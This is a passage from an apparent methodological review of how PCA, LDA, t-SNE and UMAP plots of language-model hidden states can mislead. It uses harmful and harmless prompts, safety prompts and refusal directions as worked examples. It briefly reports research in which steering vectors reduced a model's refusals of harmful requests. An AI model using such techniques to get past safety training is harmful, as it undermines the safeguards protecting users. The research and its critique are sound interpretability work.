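For two groups of equal size, the variance along the line joining the centroids is the within-group variance along that line plus D²/4, as the previous section showed. PCA compares this total with the variance in other directions, and a two-component plot keeps the two directions with the most variance.

Suppose two groups of equal size each have variance 1 along the line joining their centroids. Two other directions, perhaps reflecting the prompts' topic and style, are unrelated to the labels and have variances 9 and 8. If the centroids are 4 apart, the total variance along the line between them is 1 + 16/4 = 5. This direction ranks third, so a two-dimensional PCA plot leaves it out and the groups lie on top of each other. Yet if the groups are normally distributed, a cut halfway between the centroids puts only about 2% of the prompts in the wrong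 group.

The explained variance gives no warning of this. With no other directions in play, the two plotted components account for 17/22 of the variance, or 77%, which most readers would take as a sign of a faithful picture. The more useful figure is the share of the squared centroid distance that falls in the plane:

share = [(v₁ · (μB − μA))² + (v₂ · (μB − μA))²] / D²

In this example, the share is zero.

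The group direction enters the plot when 1 + D²/4 exceeds 8, which happens at a distance of about 5.3. More generally, D has to exceed 2√(λ − σ²), where σ² is the within-group variance along the line and λ is the second-largest variance among the unrelated directions. (If σ² is already larger than λ, the direction is in the plot at any distance.) Now suppose that D grows steadily over four layers while everything else stays the same:

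| Centroid distance | Variance along the line | Prompts misplaced by a halfway cut | Two-component plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.25 | 6.7% | Groups overlap completely |
| 4 | 5 | 2.3% | Groups overlap completely |
| 5 | 7.25 | 0.6% | Groups overlap completely |
| 6 | 10 | 0.1% | Groups separate along the first component |

The distance between the groups grew by the same amount from each layer to the next, and the groups were already easy to tell apart at the first layer. But in a row of PCA plots, the model would seem to start distinguishing them only at the fourth. With real samples, the jump in the plots is slightly less abrupt, because when the variances along two directions are nearly equal, the second component is a mixture of those directions and the groups look partly separated.

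The groups can also appear in the plot without moving at all. If D stays at 4 and the variance of 8 drops to 4, the group direction moves up to second place only because the unrelated variation shrank. Matching the prompts closely in topic and wording helps in the same way, by reducing the unrelated variance that could take up the two axes.

The threshold also depends on group sizes. With nine harmless prompts for every harmful one, the between-group part of the variance is only 0.09D², so the threshold rises from 5.3 to 8.8.

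### Choices that change the picture

In the example above, PCA used both groups. A researcher could instead fit it to the harmless prompts alone and project both groups onto the result, perhaps to see whether harmful prompts fall outside the normal range. The variances that PCA compares are then 9, 8 and 1 however far apart the groups are, so the plot in this example never shows the separation, even with centroids 100 apart. A plane fitted to one group shows only the part of a difference that lies along the directions in which that group varies most.

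To plot a series of layers, one can either refit PCA at each layer or project every layer onto the same plane. With refitting, the axes can mean different things at different layers, so the first component may follow topic at layer 10 and harmfulness at layer 20. A single plane keeps the axes the same, but it is fitted to only one layer. If later layers represent the same distinction in another direction, the groups will seem to merge.

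The sign of a component is arbitrary, because if v is an eigenvector then so is −v. Harmful prompts can therefore appear on the left of one plot and on the right of the next without any change in the model.

Some researchers first standardise the data by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This prevents a few coordinates with very large values from dominating, but it can also remove the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank directions. If the three directions in the threshold example are coordinates, all three have variance 1 after standardising, and PCA cannot rank them. The centroid distance shrinks from 4 to 1.79 although the groups overlap as much as before, so distances from standardised and raw data are not comparable.

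A researcher can also project new prompts onto a plane fitted to other prompts, using the original mean and eigenvectors. This is a fairer test of a pattern, because the new prompts did not influence the plane. The plot still will not show any direction in which only the new prompts vary.

### Zheng and colleagues on safety prompts

Many later plots resemble those that Zheng and colleagues made to study safety prompts, the instructions to behave responsibly that developers place before a user's question. They considered two explanations for why such prompts work. A safety prompt might help models recognise harmful questions they would otherwise miss, or models might already recognise these questions and the prompt only makes them more likely to refuse.

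Zheng and colleagues used the 200 matched questions described earlier and eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model received every question four times, once alone and once after each of three safety prompts: the official prompt for Llama 2, a shortened version of it, and a prompt from the company Mistral. That makes eight groups and 800 points per model. They recorded the hidden state of the last input token at the top layer and fitted one PCA to all eight groups together.

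One plot coloured the points by harmfulness. A logistic regression set the boundary between harmful and harmless questions, and arrows showed how far each safety prompt moved the questions. The other plot coloured the points by refusal rate. A second logistic regression set the boundary between refused and accepted questions, and the "refusal direction" was the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

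The plots showed that harmful and harmless questions were largely separate even without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. All three safety prompts moved the questions in similar directions, usually partly along the refusal direction. The researchers concluded that safety prompts raise the overall tendency to refuse but do not clearly improve recognition of harm. The models' behaviour is consistent with this. The official Llama 2 prompt cut the share of harmful questions that the model orca-2 complied with from 54% to 2%. But the same prompt raised the share of harmless questions that llama-2-chat refused from 4% to 21%, when that model was already refusing every harmful question without it.

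The plot most strongly supports the finding that the groups are separate without a safety prompt. A line that divides the groups in the plane corresponds to a flat boundary that divides them in the full space, and PCA finds the plane without using the group labels.

The claim that safety prompts don't increase the separation is weaker, because the separation could have increased in directions the plot doesn't show. The first two components explain between 23% (codellama-instruct) and 55% (llama-2-chat) of the variance. In codellama-instruct, the second component explains 3.4% and the third 3.2%, so which of them became the vertical axis was nearly a matter of chance. Zheng and colleagues also checked the third to sixth components and found neither a clear separation nor any improvement from safety prompts. But the first six components together explain only 34% of the variance in codellama-instruct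 and at most 72% in any model. The groups were also largely separate without safety prompts, which left little room for a visible improvement. Comparing Cohen's d on held-out questions with and without the safety prompt would have tested the claim more directly.

The arrows also need some caution. An arrow with a random direction has a positive component along the refusal direction half the time, so "some component" is an easy standard to meet. The refusal direction was also fitted to the same points, including those with safety prompts. If those points have higher refusal rates, the fit will tend to tilt towards them. The similarity of the three movements is less surprising than it looks, since one prompt is just the opening of another. The comparison didn't include neutral text of similar length, so part of the movement could come from having any instruction before the question.

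An intervention provides better evidence for the refusal direction. Zheng and colleagues replaced the words of the safety prompt with trainable vectors, which they trained to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones the opposite way, within the space of the first four components. Averaged over the eight models, compliance with one set of new harmful questions fell from 9.8% with the ordinary Llama 2 prompt to 1.6%, and refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. Without the part of the training objective that uses the refusal direction, compliance with the harmful questions was 7.8%. This suggests that the direction is connected to refusal, although trained vectors can affect the model in other ways too.

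The same experiment shows that the dimensions outside the plot matter. The training objective penalized changes to the hidden state outside the four components. When the researchers removed this penalty, the models' average win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

They also projected new questions into the original plane for one of the models, mistral-instruct-v0.1, and copied both boundaries from the original plot. Under the trained prompt, the new harmful questions moved along the refusal direction and the new harmless ones moved against it. Few later studies test a plane by projecting new questions into it.

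### When two components are not enough

The threshold example has a close counterpart in a real model. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) examined whether hidden states with more dimensions make it easier to steer models past their safety training. They fitted PCA to harmful and benign prompts together, using the last token at the last layer. The two groups separated fairly clearly in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2, but overlapped in Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a chat model from Google.

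The Gemma model refused 92% of harmful requests and none of the benign ones, so it must have distinguished them somehow, even though a plot of the first two principal components did not separate them. When Teo and colleagues added the third component, a flat plane separated the groups. The distinction was present in the last layer but ranked too low in variance to show in a two-dimensional plot.

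Their steering experiments also show that the model had a usable direction for harm. Adding a difference-in-means vector to its hidden states, at a layer and token position chosen for their effect, raised refusals of benign requests from 0% to 62%. The reverse intervention cut refusals of harmful requests from 92% to 41%. The vector may not have come from the last layer, so this doesn't explain the plot, but it gives further reason not to read the overlap as a sign that the model can't tell harmful requests from benign ones.

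This case weakens another argument in the same paper. Teo and colleagues also plotted prompts about positive and negative emotions in four models of different sizes. The groups overlapped at the third layer in all four models, and at the last layer they formed distinct clusters only in the models with more than 3,000 dimensions. The researchers take this as evidence that abstract concepts become linear directions only in large models. But in the smaller models, the emotion direction could have ranked third or lower among the principal components, as harm did in Gemma, and so been left out of the plot. The paper's linear probes are better evidence, since they use the full hidden state. The probes did clearly better on emotions left out of the training in models with more than 2,000 dimensions.

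Groups that overlap in the first three components may still separate along a fourth or a tenth. Teo and colleagues built two modified versions of Gemma, designed to make harm harder to represent along a single line, and found the groups still mixed in three dimensions. The case for the modification again depends on the probes, whose held-out accuracy fell in the modified versions of Llama and Gemma, and slightly in those of Qwen2.

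### Two examples from 2026

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* uses a joint PCA in much the same way as Zheng and colleagues, but also measures distances in the plot. The researchers took the final layer, standardised the coordinates, and fitted two components to four groups: benign and harmful prompts, each read before the reasoning and before the answer. They then measured the distance between the benign and harmful centroids inside the plane:

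| Model | Before the reasoning | Before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 18.63 | 49.61 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 8.48 | 59.11 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 15.22 | 64.06 |

They interpret the increase as a sign that the models distinguish safe from unsafe requests much more strongly when they are about to answer. However, a distance in the PCA plane is only a lower limit on the distance in the full space, and with four groups the plot can understate some distances much more than others.

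Suppose the two stages are 10 apart, and the benign and harmful centroids are 6 apart before the answer and 5 apart before the reasoning. Suppose these three differences are at right angles to one another and every group has variance 1 in all directions. With four equal groups, the variances along the three directions are 1 + 10²/4 = 26, 1 + 6²/8 = 5.5 and 1 + 5²/8 = 4.1. The last two divide by 8 because each difference involves only half the points. The plot keeps the two directions with the largest variance, so it shows the correct distance of 6 before the answer but a distance of 0 before the reasoning, where the true distance is 5.

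We don't know whether something like this happened in the three models. A separate PCA for each stage would help, and measuring the centroid distance in the full space would avoid the problem. The paper makes one comparison in the full space, using the average cosine similarity between pairs of prompts at every layer. In the deeper layers, benign and harmful prompts were much less similar before the answer than before the reasoning. This supports the direction of the result but not the particular distances in the plot, though cosine similarity depends on any offset the hidden states share.

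*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* interprets its PCA plots more cautiously, calling them exploratory and warning that PCA is only a low-dimensional approximation. The study compared six versions of 653 messages about emotional distress: the original and five rewrites, including one as a record for documentation and one as a question from within an institution. The plots show partly overlapping groups. In Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, the documentation versions lie visibly apart from several of the others.

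The plots show layers chosen because linear probes performed well there. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it means the plots can't also serve as evidence of where in the network the groups separate. The plots are also coloured by how the message was framed, whereas the probes predicted how strongly the model's response interpreted the user's feelings. A clear cluster of documentation messages therefore shows that the hidden states reflect the messages' wording, but a link to the response needs separate evidence.

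The other three studies rely mainly on the final layer. Zheng and colleagues chose it partly because the model computes its next-word prediction from that layer's hidden state with a linear map. But that hidden state is therefore close to a prediction of the next word, so two groups may separate because one set of replies begins with "I" and the other with "Here". A single layer also can't show where in the model the distinction arose. Some software applies an extra normalisation to the last hidden state before returning it, so the final layer may not be directly comparable with the others.

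### PCA and linear discriminant analysis

PCA can miss the groups because it does not use the labels. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is an alternative that uses them to find the direction with the highest ratio of between-group to within-group variance. For two groups, this is the best direction from the previous section, Σ⁻¹(μB − μA), where Σ is the covariance within the groups. LDA gives at most one fewer direction than there are groups, so two groups give a single axis, and a two-dimensional plot needs a second axis from another source.

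The slanted groups from the previous section, which lie diagonally side by side, show what LDA can gain. If they are normally distributed, the directions compare as follows:

| Direction | Share of total variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 88% | 0.71 |
| Second principal component | 12% | 0.97 |
| LDA direction | not applicable | 0.995 |

The component with less variance separates the groups far better than the one with more, and LDA does better still.

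LDA can separate almost any groups when there are more dimensions than prompts. Three dimensions are already enough for four prompts with the hidden states P = (0, 0, 0), Q = (2, 1, 0), R = (1, 0, 1) and S = (0, 2, 3). If P and Q are labelled "harmful" and R and S "harmless", projecting on (2, −4, 5) puts both harmful prompts at 0 and both harmless ones at 7. If the pairs are P and R against Q and S, projecting on (1, 5, −1) also puts one pair at 0 and the other at 7, and (5, −3, 2) does this for P and S against Q and R. Every way of dividing the four prompts into pairs gives a perfect plot, so we can't learn anything about the labels from it.

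The same thing happens with 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. Along some directions, each group has no spread but the centroids still differ, and this is generally true even when the labels are assigned by coin toss. PCA is much less prone to this problem because it doesn't use labels, although small samples can distort its components too.

An LDA plot is therefore informative only for prompts that weren't used to fit the direction. Blending Σ with a matrix of equal spread, as described in the previous section, reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Another common remedy, applying LDA after reducing the data with PCA, makes the fit more stable, but PCA can discard the direction that separates the groups. In the threshold example with centroids 4 apart, LDA separates the groups almost perfectly on three components but not at all on two.

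A simple compromise is to split the prompts in half, use one half to choose the axes, and plot only the other half. The horizontal axis is the difference-in-means direction, and the vertical axis is the first principal component after removing that direction. In the threshold example, this plot would show the groups at every layer and the steady growth from 3 to 6.

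## What does a t-SNE plot of the groups show?

A PCA plot leaves out a difference between groups when other directions have more variance. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, is designed to place each point close to its near neighbours in the full space rather than to rank directions. It often shows groups that a PCA plot merges. But most other features of a t-SNE plot, including the gap between two clusters and the size of each, have no reliable meaning.

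### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE first converts distances in the full space into probabilities. The probability of prompt j as a neighbour of prompt i is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hi − hj‖² / 2σi²) / (sum of the same expression over all prompts other than i)

Near prompts get high probabilities and distant ones almost none. Each prompt has its own width σi, which determines how fast the probability falls with distance. Users set the widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of a prompt's probabilities. If 30 neighbours share the probability equally and the rest get none, the perplexity is 30, a common default. The software adjusts each σi until every prompt has the chosen perplexity, so the widths are larger where prompts are sparse.

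This step already discards almost all information about the distance between groups, and it discards their sizes too. For the two squares from the earlier sections, 5 units apart, with a perplexity of 2.5, the prompt at (0, 0) has a σ of 1.07. The two adjacent corners of its own square get 46% each, the opposite corner gets 8%, and the nearest member of group B gets 0.005%. Moving group B ten times as far away would change these figures by less than 0.01 percentage points. If a distant group had ten times the spread, its σ values would be ten times as large, and its members would get the same probabilities. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in such plots need not match the original space.

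The probabilities for the two directions are then averaged into one number per pair, pij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, for n prompts. For points yi and yj in the plane, t-SNE uses a different formula:

qij = [1 / (1 + ‖yi − yj‖²)] / (sum of the same expression over all pairs)

This similarity falls slowly with distance. Two points 3 units apart still have a tenth of the similarity of two points in the same place, whereas a bell curve, exp(−‖yi − yj‖²), would give them about 1/8,100. With t-SNE's formula, points must be about 90 units apart for their similarity to fall that low. This lets moderately distant prompts spread out in the plane, and it is one reason the gaps between clusters look so large.

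Finally, t-SNE adjusts the positions to make the qij match the pij. It does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pij log(pij / qij), which penalises separating real neighbours more than placing distant points together. If a pair has pij = 0.01 but qij = 0.0001, so that real neighbours lie far apart in the plot, it adds 0.046 to the sum. If the two values are swapped, so that distant points lie close together in the plot, the pair contributes −0.0005. The only penalty is then indirect, because the qij must add up to 1 and less similarity is left for other pairs. Real neighbours therefore tend to stay together, but points that are close in the plot may not be real neighbours.

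The software usually starts from a small random scatter and moves the points in many steps. Neighbours attract each other, and all pairs repel. During the first steps, called early exaggeration, the software multiplies every pij by a constant, which strengthens the attraction and pulls neighbours into tight clumps. The original version used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and the later standard program uses a factor of 12 for 250 steps.

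A t-SNE plot depends on the starting positions of its points, because the objective has many local minima. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, ran the standard program on points along a simple line in three dimensions. The random start left the line tangled in the plot, and later steps could not untangle it.

### When separate groups appear as clusters

t-SNE has theoretical support when the groups are compact and far enough apart. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that during early exaggeration, the points of a well-defined cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball. They also argue that a random start makes two clusters extremely unlikely to end up in the same place, but they did not prove this.

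*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) closed this gap for roughly spherical clusters. The proof requires most distances within a cluster to be close to a common value, and distances between clusters to exceed it by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. For normally distributed groups with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, a distance of about d^(1/4) between centroids is enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions that distance is 8, although a typical point lies 64 from its own centroid. In the paper's illustration, ten such groups merge into a single cloud under PCA but form ten clusters under t-SNE.

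The same paper shows that t-SNE can produce a cluster even when two groups have the same centroid. Arora and colleagues considered two normally distributed groups with a shared centroid, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. t-SNE gathers most of the narrower group into a visible cluster. Harmful prompts written from a single template could therefore form a cluster only because they vary less than the other prompts.

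These proofs don't fully cover ordinary use. Linderman and Steinerberger's version requires the exaggeration factor times the step size to stay below roughly the number of points. The standard values they quote, 12 and 200, multiply to 2,400, well above the few hundred prompts in most studies. The proof therefore doesn't apply to such small sets with those settings, though t-SNE may still work on them. The theorems also show only that clusters in the data produce clusters in the plot, while a reader of a plot needs to know whether the clusters in it reflect clusters in the data.

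### The same plot from strong and weak separation

Bergam and colleagues studied the reverse direction, from plot to data, and found that a t-SNE plot can't show how strongly the data cluster. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance between data points doesn't change the probabilities t-SNE computes from those distances.

Suppose there are 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts. The squared distance is 2 between any two prompts in the same group and 10 between any two in different groups. The distances are √2 = 1.41 and √10 = 3.16, so the silhouette score is (3.16 − 1.41) / 3.16 = 0.55. With a perplexity of 30, σ is 1.55 for every prompt. For each prompt, t-SNE assigns a probability of 4.4% to each of the 19 others in its group and 0.8% to each of the 20 in the other group.

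Now add 100 to every squared distance. They become 102 and 110, the distances become 10.10 and 10.49, and the silhouette falls to 0.04. But the ratio between the two probabilities is

exp(−110 / 2σ²) / exp(−102 / 2σ²) = exp(−8 / 2σ²)

which is the same as exp(−10 / 2σ²) / exp(−2 / 2σ²) before the change. The widths, the probabilities and the objective are all unchanged, so t-SNE has exactly the same set of solutions. From the same starting point it produces the same plot, apart from rounding errors.

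Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, there is another with the same t-SNE solutions and a score as close to zero as one likes. They also built such a copy of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The distances in the copy are nearly equal, but their order from shortest to longest is the same as in the original. The two t-SNE plots are almost impossible to tell apart.

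Adding 100 to every squared distance is equivalent to moving each prompt √50 = 7.1 units in its own direction, at right angles to everything else. This doesn't change the prompts' positions along the line that separates the groups, so a linear boundary across that line still divides them perfectly. The silhouette is low because the difference between the groups now accounts for very little of the distance between prompts.

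This insensitivity can be useful. When Bergam and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 250 to 4,000 for two normally distributed groups, the distances between points became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plot hardly changed. A silhouette score on the same data would have suggested that the distinction had faded. Visible clusters can therefore still be informative, but the theorem means that a reader can't tell from the plot whether the difference between the groups dominates the hidden states or barely affects them.

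### Small changes, added points and outliers

The example also shows that small changes in distance can change which groups a t-SNE plot shows. Adding 800 instead of 100 gives squared distances of 802 and 810, which differ by less than 1%. If we then split the same 40 prompts into two different groups of 20 and reassign the values 802 and 810 to match, no squared distance changes by more than 1%, but t-SNE shows the new groups instead of the old ones.

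Bergam and colleagues prove that this is possible for any two plots that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points. They took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by about 1%, which produced plots with very different shapes. They designed the changes to produce those shapes, and random changes of the same size would rarely produce such clean patterns. Still, hidden states with thousands of dimensions can be nearly equidistant, so small systematic differences, such as in prompt length, could change the plot a lot.

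A single extra point can do as much damage. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two normally distributed groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two clusters. The clusters disappeared when they added one point at the overall mean. If each dimension has variance 1 and the groups are not too far apart, the squared distance between two points from the same group is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each point to the mean is only about 2,000. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes much of the probability that t-SNE had assigned to neighbours in the same group. Lower perplexities make the effect stronger. The PCA plot barely changed, since a point at the mean adds no variance.

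This could happen by accident if a researcher adds the overall centroid to the data as a reference marker before running t-SNE. Leaving such markers out is safer.

t-SNE has the opposite problem with outliers, which it places too close to the other points. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is very far away, so every point has some neighbours that attract it. Bergam and colleagues prove that, with many points, the gap between a lone point and the rest of the plot can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or about 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary transactions. A t-SNE plot is therefore a poor way to look for unusual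 prompts, such as a new kind of attack.

### Clusters that t-SNE misses

t-SNE can also fail to show groups that are there. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give five examples from fields such as biology and particle physics. In each dataset, near neighbours mostly belonged to the same known class, but the t-SNE plot was a ball, a tangle or a mass of small fragments.

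For the three smallest datasets, neither varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 nor using two better optimisation methods brought out the main groups. The better optimisers usually reached a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the quantity t-SNE minimises, but the plots were no clearer. Another visualisation method showed the groups well, even though its plots scored worse on t-SNE's objective. The failure therefore comes from the objective, and further optimisation would not fix it.

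Yang and colleagues also found that none of the datasets they tested met the conditions of the two positive theorems. One condition requires every pair of points in the same cluster to have a reasonably high neighbour probability. Two interlocking crescents, a standard test case, violate it for 92% of such pairs, because the ends of a long, curved group are not neighbours. A widely used set of handwritten digits violates it for 48%. The five examples have between 58,000 and 11 million points, so similar failures may be less common with a few hundred prompts, but groups of any size can be elongated.

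*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) examines the best possible t-SNE solution, which the software may never reach. If all points are equally far apart, that solution puts them all in the same place. If the points are random on a sphere in many dimensions and all use the same fixed width, it puts nearly all of them in a tiny ball. Plotting software normally rescales the picture to fill the frame, so a nearly collapsed solution can look like an ordinary plot.

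This seems to conflict with the positive theorems. Li and Mossel removed a thin band around the middle of the sphere, leaving two caps that t-SNE should separate according to Arora and colleagues' result, but the best solution still puts all the points almost on top of one another. Both results could hold if the caps separate within that tiny ball, and Li and Mossel's numerical examples mainly support this explanation. The theorems of Linderman and Steinerberger and of Arora and colleagues describe the picture immediately after early exaggeration. Li and Mossel observed that this picture differs considerably from the final one, which is the one papers publish.

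### A t-SNE plot as confirmation

Researchers often use projections to confirm a result as well as to explore data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds both uses in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and warns that they can lead to biased or spurious interpretations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) provides an example from language models.

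Aiersilan ran true and false answers to the same questions through three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose false answers imitate common human errors, linear probes reached a held-out AUROC of 0.904 to 0.915 at the best layer. Aiersilan then drew t-SNE plots for Llama at layer 14 and Qwen at layer 19, with a perplexity of 30, and reported two distinct clusters in each. According to the paper, the Qwen plot confirms that the probe had found a "genuine geometric separation" and not an artefact of the classifier.

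The plots offer some evidence that true and false answers are separated. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so if the two groups occupy different parts of the plot, near neighbours in the original space probably tend to share a label. But the plot can't be used to confirm the size of the separation, and the probe results suggest that it is modest. Held-out accuracy on TruthfulQA was 82.5% for Llama's linear probe and 80.8% for Qwen's, so each probe misclassified nearly one answer in five. If the probe scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.914 corresponds to groups about 1.9 standard deviations apart, which overlap considerably. A plot with two distinct clusters and a narrow gap between them therefore probably overstates the separation.

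Aiersilan chose which layers to plot by probe performance, as the study of mental health messages did, so the plots are not evidence independent of the probe results. The paper lists one perplexity and one general random seed, so it is unclear how much the plots would vary with other values.

Two other results in the same paper address the worry about artefacts more directly: the probes' performance on answers they were not trained on, and a pair of PCA plots of the same two layers, in which Aiersilan also reports clear separation. PCA is a linear projection, so it can't create a gap that is absent from the full space, whereas t-SNE can greatly enlarge a small one.

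Aiersilan also divided the centroid distance by the within-group spread in the full space to get a separation ratio. In six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, this ratio was highest before the first layer had processed the text, and the true and false answers overlapped heavily in the plots of those hidden states. Aiersilan attributes these peaks to the identity of individual words. The highest ratio and the clearest plot often came from different layers, so neither is a substitute for the other.

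### Why plots of different layers are not comparable

A row of t-SNE plots, one per layer, can't show that the groups move apart from layer to layer, although many papers present it that way. The orientation of each plot is arbitrary, because rotating or reflecting all the points leaves the objective unchanged. More seriously, t-SNE is unaffected by adding a constant to all the squared input distances or multiplying them by one.

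Consider three layers with the 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts from before:

| Layer | Squared distance within groups | Squared distance between groups | Centroid distance | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 2.85 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 102 | 110 | 3.62 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 200 | 1,000 | 28.46 | 0.55 |

All three layers have the same t-SNE solutions. With the same starting point, the three plots would be identical, even though the silhouette falls and recovers and the centroid distance grows tenfold. With different random starts, the plots could differ, but only because of the starts. Conversely, a small change in distances from one layer to the next can rearrange the plot.

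Fitting one t-SNE to all layers together gives them a common frame, but the plot may mostly show which layer each point came from, because hidden states from the same layer are often closer to one another than to anything in other layers. Starting each layer's t-SNE from the previous layer's solution makes the sequence smoother and easier to follow, but the gaps between groups still have no common scale across layers.

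A score computed from the plotted coordinates has the same weaknesses as the plot, even though it looks more objective. Bergam and colleagues constructed data with silhouette scores arbitrarily close to 0 for which a t-SNE solution has a silhouette score of exactly 1. A reader who saw only the t-SNE score would conclude that the groups were as distinct as possible.

The falling silhouette that Harada and Hamada reported for deeper layers is a score of this kind, computed on UMAP coordinates. UMAP also connects near neighbours and then arranges the points by attraction and repulsion. In the same coordinates, the mean distance between questionnaire statements about the same personality trait generally rose with depth, which they interpret as less compact groups. But distances in UMAP coordinates have no fixed relation to distances between hidden states, so the mean distance could rise even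 if the statements' hidden states moved closer together.

The small sample is also a problem. The questionnaire has 12 statements for each of five traits, so each statement has only 11 others about the same trait. UMAP programs commonly use 15 neighbours by default. With that setting, every neighbourhood would include statements about other traits even if the model separated the traits perfectly. Computing the same two scores from the full hidden states would show whether the decline comes from the model or the projection.

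UMAP shares several of t-SNE's other problems. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, it was just as unstable for nearly equidistant points, and it tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point. An added constant did change the positions of the clusters, but not the overall impression. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers to check anything they find in a UMAP plot by experiment.

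### Checks that help

The simplest check is to repeat t-SNE with several random seeds and several perplexities, such as 5, 15, 30 and 50, and to show all the plots. Clusters that appear in only one plot deserve little weight. The perplexity should be well below the size of the smallest group. In the example with 20 prompts per group, a perplexity of 30 forces 17% of each prompt's probability onto the other group. Li and Mossel point out that a perplexity of n − 1 or more makes all neighbours equally likely, so the plot contains no information about the data.

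Agreement between runs doesn't show how well separated the groups are. The groups with a silhouette of 0.04 would look just as stable across seeds as those with 0.55, because t-SNE receives identical probabilities in both cases. Agreement between methods can mislead for a similar reason. Linderman and Steinerberger show that t-SNE's early phase behaves much like spectral clustering, a standard way of finding groups from near neighbours, and they warn against using one to verify the other.

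Starting t-SNE from the first two principal components, scaled down to a small size, makes the plot repeatable and gives it a meaningful initial arrangement. It can reduce the kind of tangling that Linderman and Steinerberger saw with random starts. But it also makes the result depend on what PCA shows, so a few random starts are still useful for comparison. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE is a separate, common practice, and it can discard the group difference altogether. It also doesn't stop t-SNE from exaggerating clusters. Bergam and colleagues tried it on 1,000 points from two groups and still got similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

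Shuffling the labels tests whether they are related to the layout of the plot. Because t-SNE doesn't use the labels, the researcher can keep the points where they are and recolour them at random many times. If some of the shuffled versions look about as well separated as the real one, the plot provides no evidence that the labels and the layout are related. For matched prompts, such as a true and a false answer to the same question, the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs. A clear difference from the shuffled versions shows that the labels are related to the layout, but not how large the separation is in the full space.

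To show how well the groups separate, the figure needs full-space measurements beside it, such as Cohen's d on held-out prompts. Readers can judge how far to trust the layout from the share of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its ten nearest in the plot. With 200 prompts, a random layout would preserve about 5% of these neighbours.

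## Can measurements from different layers be compared?

Most layer-by-layer studies plot the gap between the groups against layer number. Longer vectors usually lie further apart, so a rise in centroid distance may show only that hidden states get longer with depth, not that the groups are better separated. Dividing the distance by the spread corrects for length, but a few very large coordinates can still dominate the result. The direction that separates the groups also changes from layer to layer.

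### Longer hidden states, larger distances

Suppose one layer holds the two squares from the earlier sections, and the next layer doubles every hidden state.

| Measure | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 5 | 10 |
| Trace of each group's covariance | 2 | 8 |
| Energy distance | 7 | 14 |
| Fisher ratio F | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Cohen's d | 5 | 5 |
| Silhouette | 0.55 | 0.55 |

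The groups overlap as much as before. The doubling also makes little difference to the model, because the normalisation inside each layer cancels it, as *GeoNorm* (2026) notes for RMSNorm. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that a coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next layer computes. Length matters mainly because later additions turn a long vector less than a short one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B the hidden state grew quickly while the layers' contributions grew more slowly.

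Estimates of how much activation vectors lengthen across layers vary widely. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, say the length often grows by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth factors of only 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. Some growth follows from addition alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that L independent random contributions of length 1 add up to a vector of length about √L, so going from 4 contributions to 16 doubles the length. If the contributions all pointed the same way, the length would quadruple.

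The spread within the groups is a better divisor for the centroid distance than the average length of the hidden states. Much of that length may come from an offset shared by both groups, which doesn't affect the spread. In the example, the average length is 3.94, so the ratio of distance to length is 5/3.94 = 1.27. Adding 100 to every first coordinate leaves the groups exactly as separate, but the ratio falls to 0.05.

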